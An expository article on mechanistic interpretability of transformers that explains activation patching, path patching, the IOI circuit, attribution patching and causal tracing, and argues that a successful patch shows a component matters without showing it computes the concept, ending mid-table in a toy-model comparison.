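# Component-level and feature-level explanations of transformer behaviour: what patching shows and what it leaves open

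## Components, features and two kinds of explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal computations of a neural network produce its outputs. Most of the work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, and much of it relies on patching, an experiment in which a researcher replaces an internal activation in one run of the model with its value from another run and measures how the output changes. In a component-level explanation, the researcher names a part of the architecture on which a behaviour depends, such as one attention head. In a feature-level explanation, the researcher also names what that part contributes, such as the information that the subject of a sentence is plural. Patching a component supports a component-level explanation fairly directly, but it is much harder to get from there to a feature-level explanation.

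### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. At every position in the text, the model keeps a running sum called the residual stream. Every component reads from this sum and adds its output to it. The components are the attention heads, the attention layers that group them, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers.

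Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write a layer as two additions. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ when the layer begins, then

$$x_i^{mid} = x_i + \sum_h head_h(i), \qquad x_i^{new} = x_i^{mid} + MLP(x_i^{mid}).$$

These formulas leave out bias terms and the normalisation step that rescales each vector before a component reads it.

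An attention head moves information between positions, and no other kind of component does. Its output at position $i$ is a weighted sum over that position and the earlier ones:

$$head(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad a_{ij} = softmax_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ determine where the head takes information from, and the matrix $W_O W_V$ determines what it copies. The number $d_h$ is the width of the head. Once the weights $a_{ij}$ are fixed, the rest of the head is linear.

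An MLP works on each position separately. In the plain version it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each coordinate, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$MLP(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x) = \sum_u n_u w_u, \qquad n_u = \sigma(w^{in}_u \cdot x).$$

Each $n_u$ is a neuron: one coordinate of the MLP's hidden layer, after the nonlinearity. The neuron responds to a pattern $w^{in}_u$ in its input and adds the vector $w_u$ to the residual stream in proportion to its response. Many recent models, Llama 3 among them, use a gated MLP called SwiGLU, which multiplies two readings of the input:

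$$MLP(x) = W_{out}\big(SiLU(W_{gate}x) \odot W_{up}x\big), \qquad SiLU(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and a neuron is one coordinate of the product. A gated neuron can take large values of either sign, unlike a plain neuron with the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

After the last layer, another matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Since the residual stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, apart from the effect of normalisation. The logit difference is the logit of the right next token minus that of a chosen wrong one, so it splits into one direct contribution per component. A component also acts indirectly, by changing the input to later components.

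### Why one neuron or layer may serve many concepts

The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status that the axes of the residual stream lack. One could rotate the whole residual stream, undo the rotation in the surrounding weights, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Neurons therefore seem a natural place to search for meaning, but researchers keep finding neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a neuron polysemantic if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and interventions on it affect the behaviour tied to both. They report that such neurons are widespread but treat the cause as unsettled.

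The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. There are only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, so some feature directions overlap, and reading one feature picks up interference from others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. One ReLU reads $f_1$ from $h$ and another reads $f_2$ from $-h$, and both are right unless the two features are active together. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, both are active on one input in 10,000 on average, and the ReLU readings account for about 99% of each feature's variance. A linear reading of $h$ accounts for at most 50%, however rare the features are.

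Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along two neuron axes and are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, while the feature directions stay perpendicular. Barez and colleagues, who still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose in networks that had enough neurons for every feature. Whether or not that hypothesis holds, evidence that a whole MLP layer matters for some behaviour leaves many candidates for what the layer contributed, because it adds up the outputs of thousands of neurons on every token.

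This is why "concept", "feature" and "latent" need separate definitions. A concept is a human-understandable property that an explanation attributes to the model, such as "the subject is plural". Barez and colleagues also allow concepts that people have no description for, but an explanation has to use ones that people can understand. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that someone proposes as the model's own variable for a concept. A latent is one learned unit of a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few units out of many, while a transcoder learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. A latent is only a candidate feature until someone tests it, and even a feature that passes its tests may be one of several for the same concept. For example, Barez and colleagues note that a direction that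 steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only way the model represents refusing.

### Four claims about one prompt

Take the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", which a competent model should continue with "are" and not "is". Suppose a researcher is studying one MLP layer at the position of "cabinet", the last token, where the model predicts the verb. There are at least four things the researcher might claim:

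1. The component matters for the output.
2. Its activation carries the concept "the subject is plural".
3. The model uses a particular feature there to choose the verb.
4. The component computes that feature.

The evidence for claim 1 is that the gap between the scores of "are" and "is" shrinks when the researcher replaces the MLP's output with its output from a run on "The key to the cabinet".

For claim 2, the researcher has to show that the activation alone is enough to tell plural subjects from singular ones. The standard tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on BERT, an older 12-layer transformer that fills in masked words and sees the text on both sides. At noun positions, the probes recovered nearly all the information about grammatical number in every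 layer. At the position of a masked verb, they recovered none at the bottom of the network and nearly all of it by the middle layers.

A readable concept may still play no part in the output, and claim 3 rules that out for a named feature. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) built a probe with the same form as an attention head and trained it to recover a sentence's syntax tree from BERT's activations. The probe extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits, so a head of that form could extract most of the syntactic information. But none of BERT's own heads had attention weights that looked much like syntax trees. This doesn't show that BERT ignores syntax, because several heads might each use a piece of the tree. There is better evidence that BERT uses grammatical number. When Lasri and colleagues erased the directions their probes had found, BERT's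 accuracy at choosing the verb form fell along with the amount of readable information. The directions were also specific to nouns or verbs, since erasing the verb directions at the noun, or the noun directions at the verb, did almost no harm.

Claim 4 is about where the feature came from. The MLP at "cabinet" might produce it, or might pass on information that an attention head had already copied from "keys". The experiments for the other three claims could give the same results in both cases.

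The claims rise in strength in that each needs a further kind of evidence, but they don't form a chain of implications. For example, a component could compute a feature that nothing downstream uses, which would make claim 4 true and claim 3 false. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a similar six-level scale, from "some decoder can extract it" to an account that predicts the results of new interventions. They also warn against treating the levels as a universal chain of implications.

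### Computing and relaying

A component relays a value if the value was already available at its input and it passes the value on. A component computes a value if the value was not already available at its input and the component produces it through its own nonlinearity or attention. An attention head's input includes every position the head can read.

In the example prompt, the information that "keys" is plural is probably available from the first layer, since it belongs to the word itself. A head that copies this information to the position of "cabinet" is relaying it. "The subject of the coming verb is plural" is a different concept, because it also requires identifying "keys", not "cabinet", as the subject. If the subject's identity isn't available at the head's input, and the head's attention weights determine it, the head has computed something. So whether a component computes or relays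 a concept can depend on how the concept is worded.

When Lasri and colleagues stopped BERT's verb position from attending directly to the noun, accuracy fell by only about 10%, but it fell by up to about 40% when they stopped all positions from attending to the noun. Much of the number information must therefore have travelled through other words in between. Components at those words could score well in a patching experiment even if they only relayed this information.

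All of this depends on what counts as "already available". In Shannon's information theory, everything in the input counts. Each layer is a function of the one before, so it can't contain information that its input lacked, as Alain and Bengio (2016) noted in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. By that standard no component ever computes anything. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, illustrate the problem with the example of an encrypted document, which has as much information about its topic as the plain text does, even though decrypting it is useful work. They build on Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), who in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* measure information relative to a limited family $V$ of readers. Computation can increase this usable information.

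Hewitt and colleagues use it to measure what a representation makes readable beyond some baseline. They took word embeddings as the baseline, but one can put a component's input there instead:

$$I_V(out \to c \mid in) = H_V(c \mid in) - H_V(c \mid in, out).$$

$H_V$ is the lowest average log loss that any reader in $V$ can reach when predicting the concept $c$. If $c$ is readable from the output and this difference is zero, the component relayed $c$. If the difference is clearly positive, the component made $c$ readable when it wasn't before.

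That leaves the choice of $V$. Pimentel and colleagues propose that a probe should have the same form as the component, which suits their question of what a component *could* extract. That principle would be useless here, because a probe of the same form as an MLP could extract from the MLP's input whatever the MLP puts into its output, so the MLP would never count as computing. The readers therefore have to be weaker than the component. Linear maps are the usual choice, with some justification, since heads and MLPs both begin by applying a linear map to what they read and so can use a linearly readable value directly. The two-feature example above shows a drawback: a linear map recovers only half the variance of a feature that a single ReLU recovers almost completely. By the linear standard that ReLU computes the feature, though one could also say that it only removed some interference.

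Researchers have put other standards into practice. *ReSAE* (2026) predicts a later layer's activation from an earlier one with an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) and treats whatever the map fails to predict as new. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) compare the directions of sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Given a latent at a layer's output, they look for latents with a similar direction at the layer's input and in the outputs of its attention and MLP. They call the feature "translated" if only the input has a match, and "newborn" if only the attention or MLP has one. This method needs no data, but it can disagree with the linear standard. BERT encodes grammatical number along different directions for nouns and verbs. If a component moved the value from one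 direction to the other, the resulting feature would be "newborn" by the similarity test but relayed by the linear one.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, faced this question in a real model, Llama 2 7B. They split single-token words in two and looked for where the model reassembles them. Each pair contained one split that the model reassembles well and one that it reassembles badly, and they patched activations from the good run into the bad one. In pairs with the same second fragment ("po|or" and "err|or"), the attention output of the model's second layer closed 53% of the gap between the two runs, while no MLP closed more than 28%. As they acknowledge, these pairs can't show whether the MLP does something of its own or passes along the signal from attention. So they built pairs with the same first fragment ("fo|lder" and "fo|od"). In these pairs, the same attention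 output closed 1% of the gap, and the MLP in that layer closed 53%.

They conclude that attention transmits a signal from the first fragment and the MLP combines it with the second. That seems likely, and the second set of pairs is a real improvement on the first. But the evidence still falls a little short of establishing claim 4, because this kind of patching doesn't test how much of the finished word a linear map could already have read from the MLP's input. An MLP that forwarded the second fragment in a form useful to later layers might also have scored well.

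The difference has practical consequences. An activation that carries a concept is a starting point for monitoring a model for, say, deceptive reasoning, but Barez and colleagues point out that checking whether a probe's alarm is false takes targeted interventions. Editing a component that only relays a value leaves the source of the value unchanged, and the value may reach the output by another route. Predicting what the model will do on unfamiliar prompts is harder still, because it requires knowing the conditions under which the feature appears, and these cannot be learned from a patching score on a fixed set of prompts. Even claim 4 does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour, since Barez and colleagues note that such control does not automatically follow from finding and causally confirming a mechanism.

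## What patching a component measures

Claim 1, that a component matters for the output, is the one that activation patching tests most directly. The experiment takes three forward passes, which are runs of the model from its input to its output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate them with "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", but the prompt about the keys works just as well:

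1. **Clean run.** The researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and saves the output of every component at every position.
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" and records the scores of "are" and "is".
3. **Patched run.** The researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet" again, but overwrites one component's output with the value saved from the clean run. Every later component then recomputes its own output from the altered residual stream.

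The two prompts form a contrast pair. They differ in the property under study, and an activation from one is patched into the run on the other. They should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other. The researcher repeats the third run for each component of interest. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so covering all its heads takes 144 patched runs per prompt.

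The usual score is the fraction of the logit difference ($LD$) that the patch restores:

$$R = \frac{LD_{patched} - LD_{corrupted}}{LD_{clean} - LD_{corrupted}}.$$

Suppose the logit difference between "are" and "is" equals 4 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run. Then the recovery is $(3-0)/(4-0)$, or 75%.

These percentages can add up to more than 100% across components, so they can't be read as each component's share of the computation. If a head copies the subject's number to "cabinet" and a later MLP depends on that head, patching either one might recover 75%, for a total of 150%. A score can also be negative, when the component's clean output makes the right answer less likely. The score also depends on the corrupted run. A competent model would probably prefer "is" after "The key to the cabinet", so the corrupted logit difference might be −4 instead of 0.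 A patched value of 3 would then be a recovery of 87.5% instead of 75%, and a patch that left the model undecided between the two verbs would score 50%.

### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, which copies a clean activation into a corrupted run, is called denoising. In noising, the researcher copies a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how much of the behaviour disappears. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual interpretation, that noising tests whether a component is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient.

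Both words need qualifying. A component that passes a denoising test is sufficient only in combination with everything that the two prompts share and with the rest of the network, which still has to turn the patched activation into a verb. A component that passes a noising test is necessary only in the sense that nothing else made up for its loss in that run. The two tests can also disagree completely. Suppose two heads, A and B, both carry the subject's number to the last position:

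| How the model uses A and B | Denoise A alone | Noise A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Full recovery | No loss |
| The model needs both heads | No recovery | Full loss |

A researcher who uses only noising will miss both heads in a redundant pair, and one who uses only denoising will miss both heads in a pair that works jointly.

### Path patching and the IOI circuit

An ordinary patch measures a component's total effect, including its effect through later components. Finding out which components influence each other requires a narrower intervention. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching for this purpose and used it to produce what is still the standard example of a component-level explanation.

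Their task was indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. GPT-2 small is good at this. Over 100,000 examples its logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. (A logit difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.)

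For path patching, the researchers paired each sentence with another of the same structure but with three unrelated names. To measure the effect of head $h$ on a later component $r$, they ran the model on the original sentence but gave $r$ the input it would have received if $h$ had produced its output from the other sentence. The change could reach $r$ through the residual stream and the MLPs, but not through other attention heads. Everything after $r$ then ran normally. This is a form of noising, so patching an important path lowers the logit difference.

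Wang and colleagues began at the logits and worked backwards:

- Three heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer, counting from 0) had a strong direct effect on the right answer. These "name movers" work at the last position, where they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.
- Four heads in layers 7 and 8 affect where the name movers attend. They are "S-inhibition" heads, because they steer attention away from the subject, "John".
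- The S-inhibition heads get their information from heads active at the second "John". Some attend to the first "John" and others to the word after it. The latter are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed. They rely in turn on heads that pass information from each token to the next.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, two of which were surprising. "Negative name movers" lower the right answer's logit, and "backup name movers" take over the copying when the regular name movers are knocked out. Knocking out all three regular name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, so noising them as a group would have suggested that they hardly mattered.

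Path patching showed which heads affected which others, but the claim that name movers copy names came from two further measurements. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more it raised that name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. When the researchers passed a name through a name mover's output matrices alone, the name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

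Another experiment tested whether the S-inhibition heads receive the name "John" itself or the position at which "John" first appeared. Patching the earlier heads with outputs from sentences that changed the position information lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using outputs from sentences with other names in the same positions lowered it less than 8% as much. The earlier heads therefore pass on mainly the position of the name. This is a claim about the content of their outputs, and it depends on a careful choice of contrast pairs.

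To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside it, replacing each outside head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit's faithfulness was 87%. These averages keep whatever is constant across those sentences, such as a head outputting some name. The circuit therefore explains which name the model picks, but not why it outputs a name at all.

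The circuit did worse on completeness. If it contained everything relevant, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have affected both equally. This held for most sets of heads, but a search for bad cases found sets where the two differed by as much as 3.09, out of an original 3.56. A smaller circuit, without the backup or negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's performance, closer than the 26-head circuit did, so a circuit can be highly faithful while leaving out heads the model can use.

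The biggest gap in the IOI circuit is the MLPs, all of which the experiments left in place. In preliminary tests, the model could still do the task after any single MLP except the first was removed, but not after all the later ones were removed together. The circuit therefore explains how heads route information about names, but almost nothing about what the MLPs contribute.

Still, the circuit led to a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence that mentioned the indirect object again raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while the rate was 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned the subject instead. The researchers concede that one could have thought of these examples without the circuit.

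### Choosing the corrupted prompt and the metric

Zhang and Nanda used the same task to test how much the results depend on the details of the experiment. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One replaces a key word with a similar word, as in all the examples so far. The other adds random noise to the word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the model's input. They patched each head in turn, averaged its effect over 500 prompts, and counted the head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. They detected different sets of heads with the two kinds of corruption, whichever metric they used.

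They suspect that noise does more than remove information. On clean prompts, the name movers give the right name 0.58 of their attention on average. With noise, these heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21, which may never happen with ordinary sentences. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean signals then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, whereas restoring them after a word replacement recovered all of it. They call this evidence tentative, but it seems a good reason to prefer replacement whenever a suitable word exists.

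The result also depends on which word the researcher replaces. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second mention of the subject, patching missed most of the name movers. When they instead corrupted the first mention and the indirect object, almost every version of the method found all three. Patching only traces information that differs between the two prompts, so a component can look unimportant because its contribution is the same in both.

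The choice of metric can also cause patching to miss a component. After a word replacement, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03. Since a probability can't fall below zero, restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, and the detection threshold was a drop of about 0.027. Restoring head 11.10, one of the negative name movers, lowered it by 0.022, so the head went undetected. Logits have no such lower limit, and the logit difference did detect the head. The logit difference also cancels out the effect of any head that raises the logits of all names equally. However, it compares only two tokens, so a patch can raise it by suppressing the wrong answer without making the right one more likely.

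### Attribution patching and integrated gradients

A patched run for each of 144 heads is affordable, but GPT-2 small also has nearly 37,000 neurons, and current models have far more. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. Let $a$ be the component's activation in the run that receives the patch, $a+\delta$ its value in the other run, and $M$ the metric. The true effect is $M(a+\delta)-M(a)$, and the estimate is

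$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

The gradient $\nabla_a M$ gives the rate at which the metric $M$ changes for small changes in the activation $a$. One backward pass computes this gradient for every component.

The attribution patching estimate is exact if the metric is linear in the activation. With a nonlinear metric such as $M(a) = a + a^2$, where $a$ is one-dimensional, patching the activation from 0 to 1 changes the metric by 2. The gradient at 0 is 1, so attribution patching estimates a change of 1, half the true effect.

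Integrated gradients corrects for this by averaging the gradient along the straight line between the two activations:

$$\delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_a M(a + t\delta)\,dt.$$

In the example, the gradient rises from 1 to 3 along the way, so its average is 2 and the estimate is right. The full integral always equals the true effect of patching that component, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The error comes from approximating the integral with a few points. Ferrando and colleagues describe the method as it was first used, to assign importance to input tokens relative to a baseline input, but the same formula works for internal activations.

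Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, investigated where the error of the plain gradient comes from. One might expect the patched component's own nonlinearity to be responsible. They found that this local curvature had almost no correlation with the curvature that matters ($r = 0.04$), which arises in the rest of the network as it responds to the patch. Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion,

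$$\hat\Delta_{corrected} = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation. In the example above, the extra term is 1 and the error disappears. For large patches they divide the path into several steps and correct each one.

They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The results vary a lot by task:

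| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia 410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

The correction works very well on some tasks, but it barely helped with factual recall and made the results worse in one case. Errors in the estimated effects can change which heads a researcher includes in a circuit. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, head 4.11 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction raised it to 12th.

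Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with the fast estimate and correcting only those whose second-order term is large relative to the first-order term. Flagging these components seems more useful than correcting them. Correcting one takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching it directly takes a single forward pass and gives the exact answer. Direct patching therefore looks like the better option for a shortlist of flagged heads. Other researchers have changed the rule for passing credit backwards through the network, as in RelP.

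### Causal tracing and the editing of facts

The most influential early use of patching studied how models recall facts, and its history shows how easily people can overstate what a patching score shows. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) called their version causal tracing. They gave the model a prompt about a subject, added noise to the subject's tokens, restored the clean state at one token and one layer, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes a later variant that separates the effects of MLPs from those of attention by holding the MLP output at its corrupted value while restoring the clean state.

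In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the MLP effects were concentrated in the early and middle layers at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues inferred that these MLPs store the facts. To check this, they edited facts at various layers and tokens using ROME, their method for changing a fact by rewriting the weights of one MLP layer. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and they carried over best to rephrased prompts when made around layer 18. The full tests covered 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in the larger GPT-J. The match between the tracing and editing results seemed to strongly confirm the inference.

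Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, questioned the use of successful edits to check tracing results. A successful edit at the traced location doesn't show that the location is necessary, that it is the best one, or that edits succeed in proportion to the tracing effect. They compared tracing effects with edit success at different layers and found that the traced location was a poor predictor of where an edit would work.

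The two findings can both be true. Averaged over many facts, tracing and editing can both favour the middle layers, even if tracing a particular fact does little to predict which layer is best for editing it. A plausible reason for the mismatch is that all layers write to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer may override a fact that the model retrieves in another.

Zhang and Nanda later found that the traced peak depended on the method. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, as was common. Corrupting the prompts with noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which was hardly noticeable when they replaced words instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement. Restoring layers jointly exaggerated it further. With noise and five-layer windows, the joint effect at the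 peak was 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately.

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can change up to 10,000 facts, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*. This is an achievement in editing, but it is now only weak evidence about where a model stores facts.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuit discovery has since become largely automatic. One widely used algorithm, ACDC, starts with every connection, or edge, between components and tests them one at a time. It replaces the signal on an edge with its corrupted value and permanently removes the edge if the output distribution changes by less than a threshold. The remaining edges form a circuit that looks like the mechanism for the task.

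Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether there is only one such circuit. In their main task, pure copying, the model sees five tokens, a target, ten distractors and the same five tokens again, and has to produce the target. They drew the tokens from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixture of all four, which gave five conditions. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

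In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined edges, and two circuits from the same band shared 38.5%, so most of the variation came from repeating the extraction with fresh examples. The differences also had little effect on the circuits' performance. Edges that ACDC selected for only one band improved accuracy on other bands by 81–97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered practically all of the full circuits' accuracy.

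To check whether these tests can detect a real difference in mechanism, the researchers trained small transformers to copy the answer from the prompt after one cue and recall it from a memorised table after another. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The method can evidently detect separate mechanisms, because in these six models the circuits for the two rules shared 21% of their edges, compared with 79% for repeated extractions of the same rule, and the components specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

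They also repeated the core of the study on subject–verb agreement, with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, like "The keys to the cabinet". The circuits again varied and again worked across bands. So two researchers who publish different circuits for this behaviour may both have given valid descriptions of the same mechanism.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which connections the test keeps. The test can keep only the selected edges, or every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected edge. For the edges common to all five conditions, the second, more lenient method gave accuracies 22 to 85 percentage points higher. The IOI circuit's 87% comes from a similarly lenient test, since Wang and colleagues kept or removed a head's whole output at a given position. That figure is therefore much weaker evidence about the connections between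 the heads than about the set of heads.

The study covers only one family of fairly small models and two simple tasks, and it did not examine features inside components, so circuits with the same accuracy may differ in what their components represent. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which the same name-mover head kept its role in the IOI task but carried different internal signals for different sentence templates.

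### The claim that a successful patch supports

These results limit what one can conclude from the 75% score at the start. The score applies to one contrast pair, one direction of patching and one metric. Averaging over many pairs extends it to prompts of that kind, but doesn't show that the component is the only route to the answer or which part of its output had the effect. The exact result is that, on the pair "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet", restoring this MLP's clean output at "cabinet" in the corrupted run recovered 75% of the logit difference between "are" and "is".

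## Why a component that matters need not compute the concept

Suppose the 75% score holds up, and on pair after pair, restoring the MLP's output at "cabinet" moves the model from "is" towards "are". It is tempting to conclude that this MLP computes "the subject is plural". Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, draw a more cautious conclusion from successful patches. They take one to suggest that the component contains information about the target feature, and that this information helps to produce the result. Even this goes beyond the measurement. To get from the score to "the MLP computes the concept $C$", the researcher needs four more premises:

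1. Of all the features that the patch transferred, the one standing for $C$ had the effect.
2. That feature really stands for $C$, and not for some other property that accompanies $C$ in these prompts.
3. $C$ was already complete in the MLP's output, so no later component had to assemble it.
4. The MLP produced $C$ itself and did not receive it from an earlier component.

Any of these can be false while the score stays at 75%.

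### What a patch transfers

The patch replaces the MLP's entire output vector. "Keys" and "key" differ in grammatical number, but also in spelling, frequency and which words tend to follow them. If the MLP's output reflects several of these differences, the patch transfers them all, and the logit difference measures only their total effect. Replacing a single direction in the output would narrow down which difference caused the effect, but the researcher would have to find the right direction.

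Averaging over many pairs rules out explanations that depend on particular words. If the patch also works for "dogs" and "dog" and for "reports" and "report", its effect can't be due to something specific to the word "keys". But averaging can't rule out a property that accompanies the concept in every pair. In pairs like these, whenever the subject is plural, the first noun is plural, at least one noun is plural, and the subject ends in "s". An MLP that detected any one of these properties could get the same score.

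Better contrast pairs can separate some of the properties the MLP might be responding to. "The key to the cabinets" contains a plural noun but has a singular subject. If the MLP's output from that prompt pushes the model towards "are" when patched into "The key to the cabinet", the MLP is responding at least partly to the presence of any plural noun. "The children near the cabinet" can test whether the MLP is responding to a final "s", since its plural subject doesn't have one. "Because of the keys, the cabinet" can test whether it is responding to a plural first noun, since that noun isn't the subject. Wang and colleagues similarly varied the names and their positions separately when studying the IOI circuit. However, each new pair rules out only alternatives that someone has thought of.

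### Three models with the same behaviour

The premises about later assembly and earlier components can fail even if the researcher knows every feature exactly and nothing is confounded. A toy example shows how. Let $a$ and $b$ be two inputs, each 0 or 1. One could think of $a$ as "this noun is the subject" and $b$ as "this noun is plural", so that "$a$ and $b$" means that the subject is plural. Here are three models with a logit difference of 4 when $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and 0 otherwise:

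| Model | What reaches the MLP | MLP output | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $a$, $b$ | $m = ReLU(a+b-1)$ | $4m$ |
| Copying | $a$, $b$, and $e = ReLU(a+b-1)$ from an earlier layer | $m = ReLU(e)$ | $4m$ |
| Gating | $a$, $b$ | $m = ReLU(b)$ | $4\,ReLU(a+m-1)$ |

The MLP computes "$a$ and $b$" only in the computing model. In the copying model, an earlier layer computes it and the MLP passes the result on. In the gating model, the MLP passes on $b$, and a later part of the network combines it with $a$.

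The obvious contrast pair has $(a,b)=(1,1)$ as the clean input and $(1,0)$ as the corrupted one. Patching the clean MLP output into the corrupted run sets $m$ to 1 in every model. The logit difference becomes 4 in the computing and copying models, and $4\,ReLU(1+1-1)=4$ in the gating model, so the recovery is 100% in all three. Full recovery on this pair therefore doesn't show that the MLP computes "$a$ and $b$", which it does only in the computing model.

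Changing the corrupted input to $(0,1)$ distinguishes the gating model from the other two. The patch again sets $m$ to 1, and the computing and copying models recover fully. In the gating model, $m$ was already 1 because $b$ is 1 in both runs, so the patch changes nothing. The later part still receives $a=0$, so recovery is 0%. In the example, the gating model's MLP signals a plural noun, and a later component checks whether that noun is the subject.

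No further contrast pair of this kind will separate the computing model from the copying model. Write any of these models as $f(x) = g(x, m(x))$, where $m(x)$ is the MLP's output on input $x$ and $g$ is everything that happens afterwards. Patching in the MLP's output from another input $x'$ gives

$$g(x, m(x')).$$

The computing and copying models have the same $m$, which is 1 only on the input $(1,1)$, and the same $g$, which is $4m$. They therefore give the same results for all 16 combinations of $x$ and $x'$, and also when the researcher deletes the MLP's output, adds noise to it or multiplies it by ten. The models differ only in how $m$ arises from the layers below, and none of these experiments tests that difference.

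Asking whether the MLP's output represents "$a$ and $b$" does not distinguish the two models either, because it does so in both, even though the MLP computes "$a$ and $b$" in only one. Millière and Buckner list three conditions from the philosophical literature for an activation to represent a feature: it carries information about the feature, it influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and it can misrepresent the feature. The MLP's output meets all three in both models. For instance, setting $m$ to 1 on the input $(1,0)$ makes the activation misrepresent "$a$ and $b$", and the model then gives the corresponding wrong answer.

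### Testing the input of the MLP

To tell the two models apart, the researcher has to intervene on what the MLP reads. The researcher runs each model on $(1,0)$, switches $b$ to 1 at the MLP's input, and holds any earlier copy of "$a$ and $b$" at 0. In the computing model, the MLP then outputs $ReLU(1+1-1)=1$, and the logit difference is 4. In the copying model, it outputs $ReLU(0)=0$, and the logit difference is 0.

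| Experiment | Computing | Copying | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch $m$ from $(1,1)$ into $(1,0)$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
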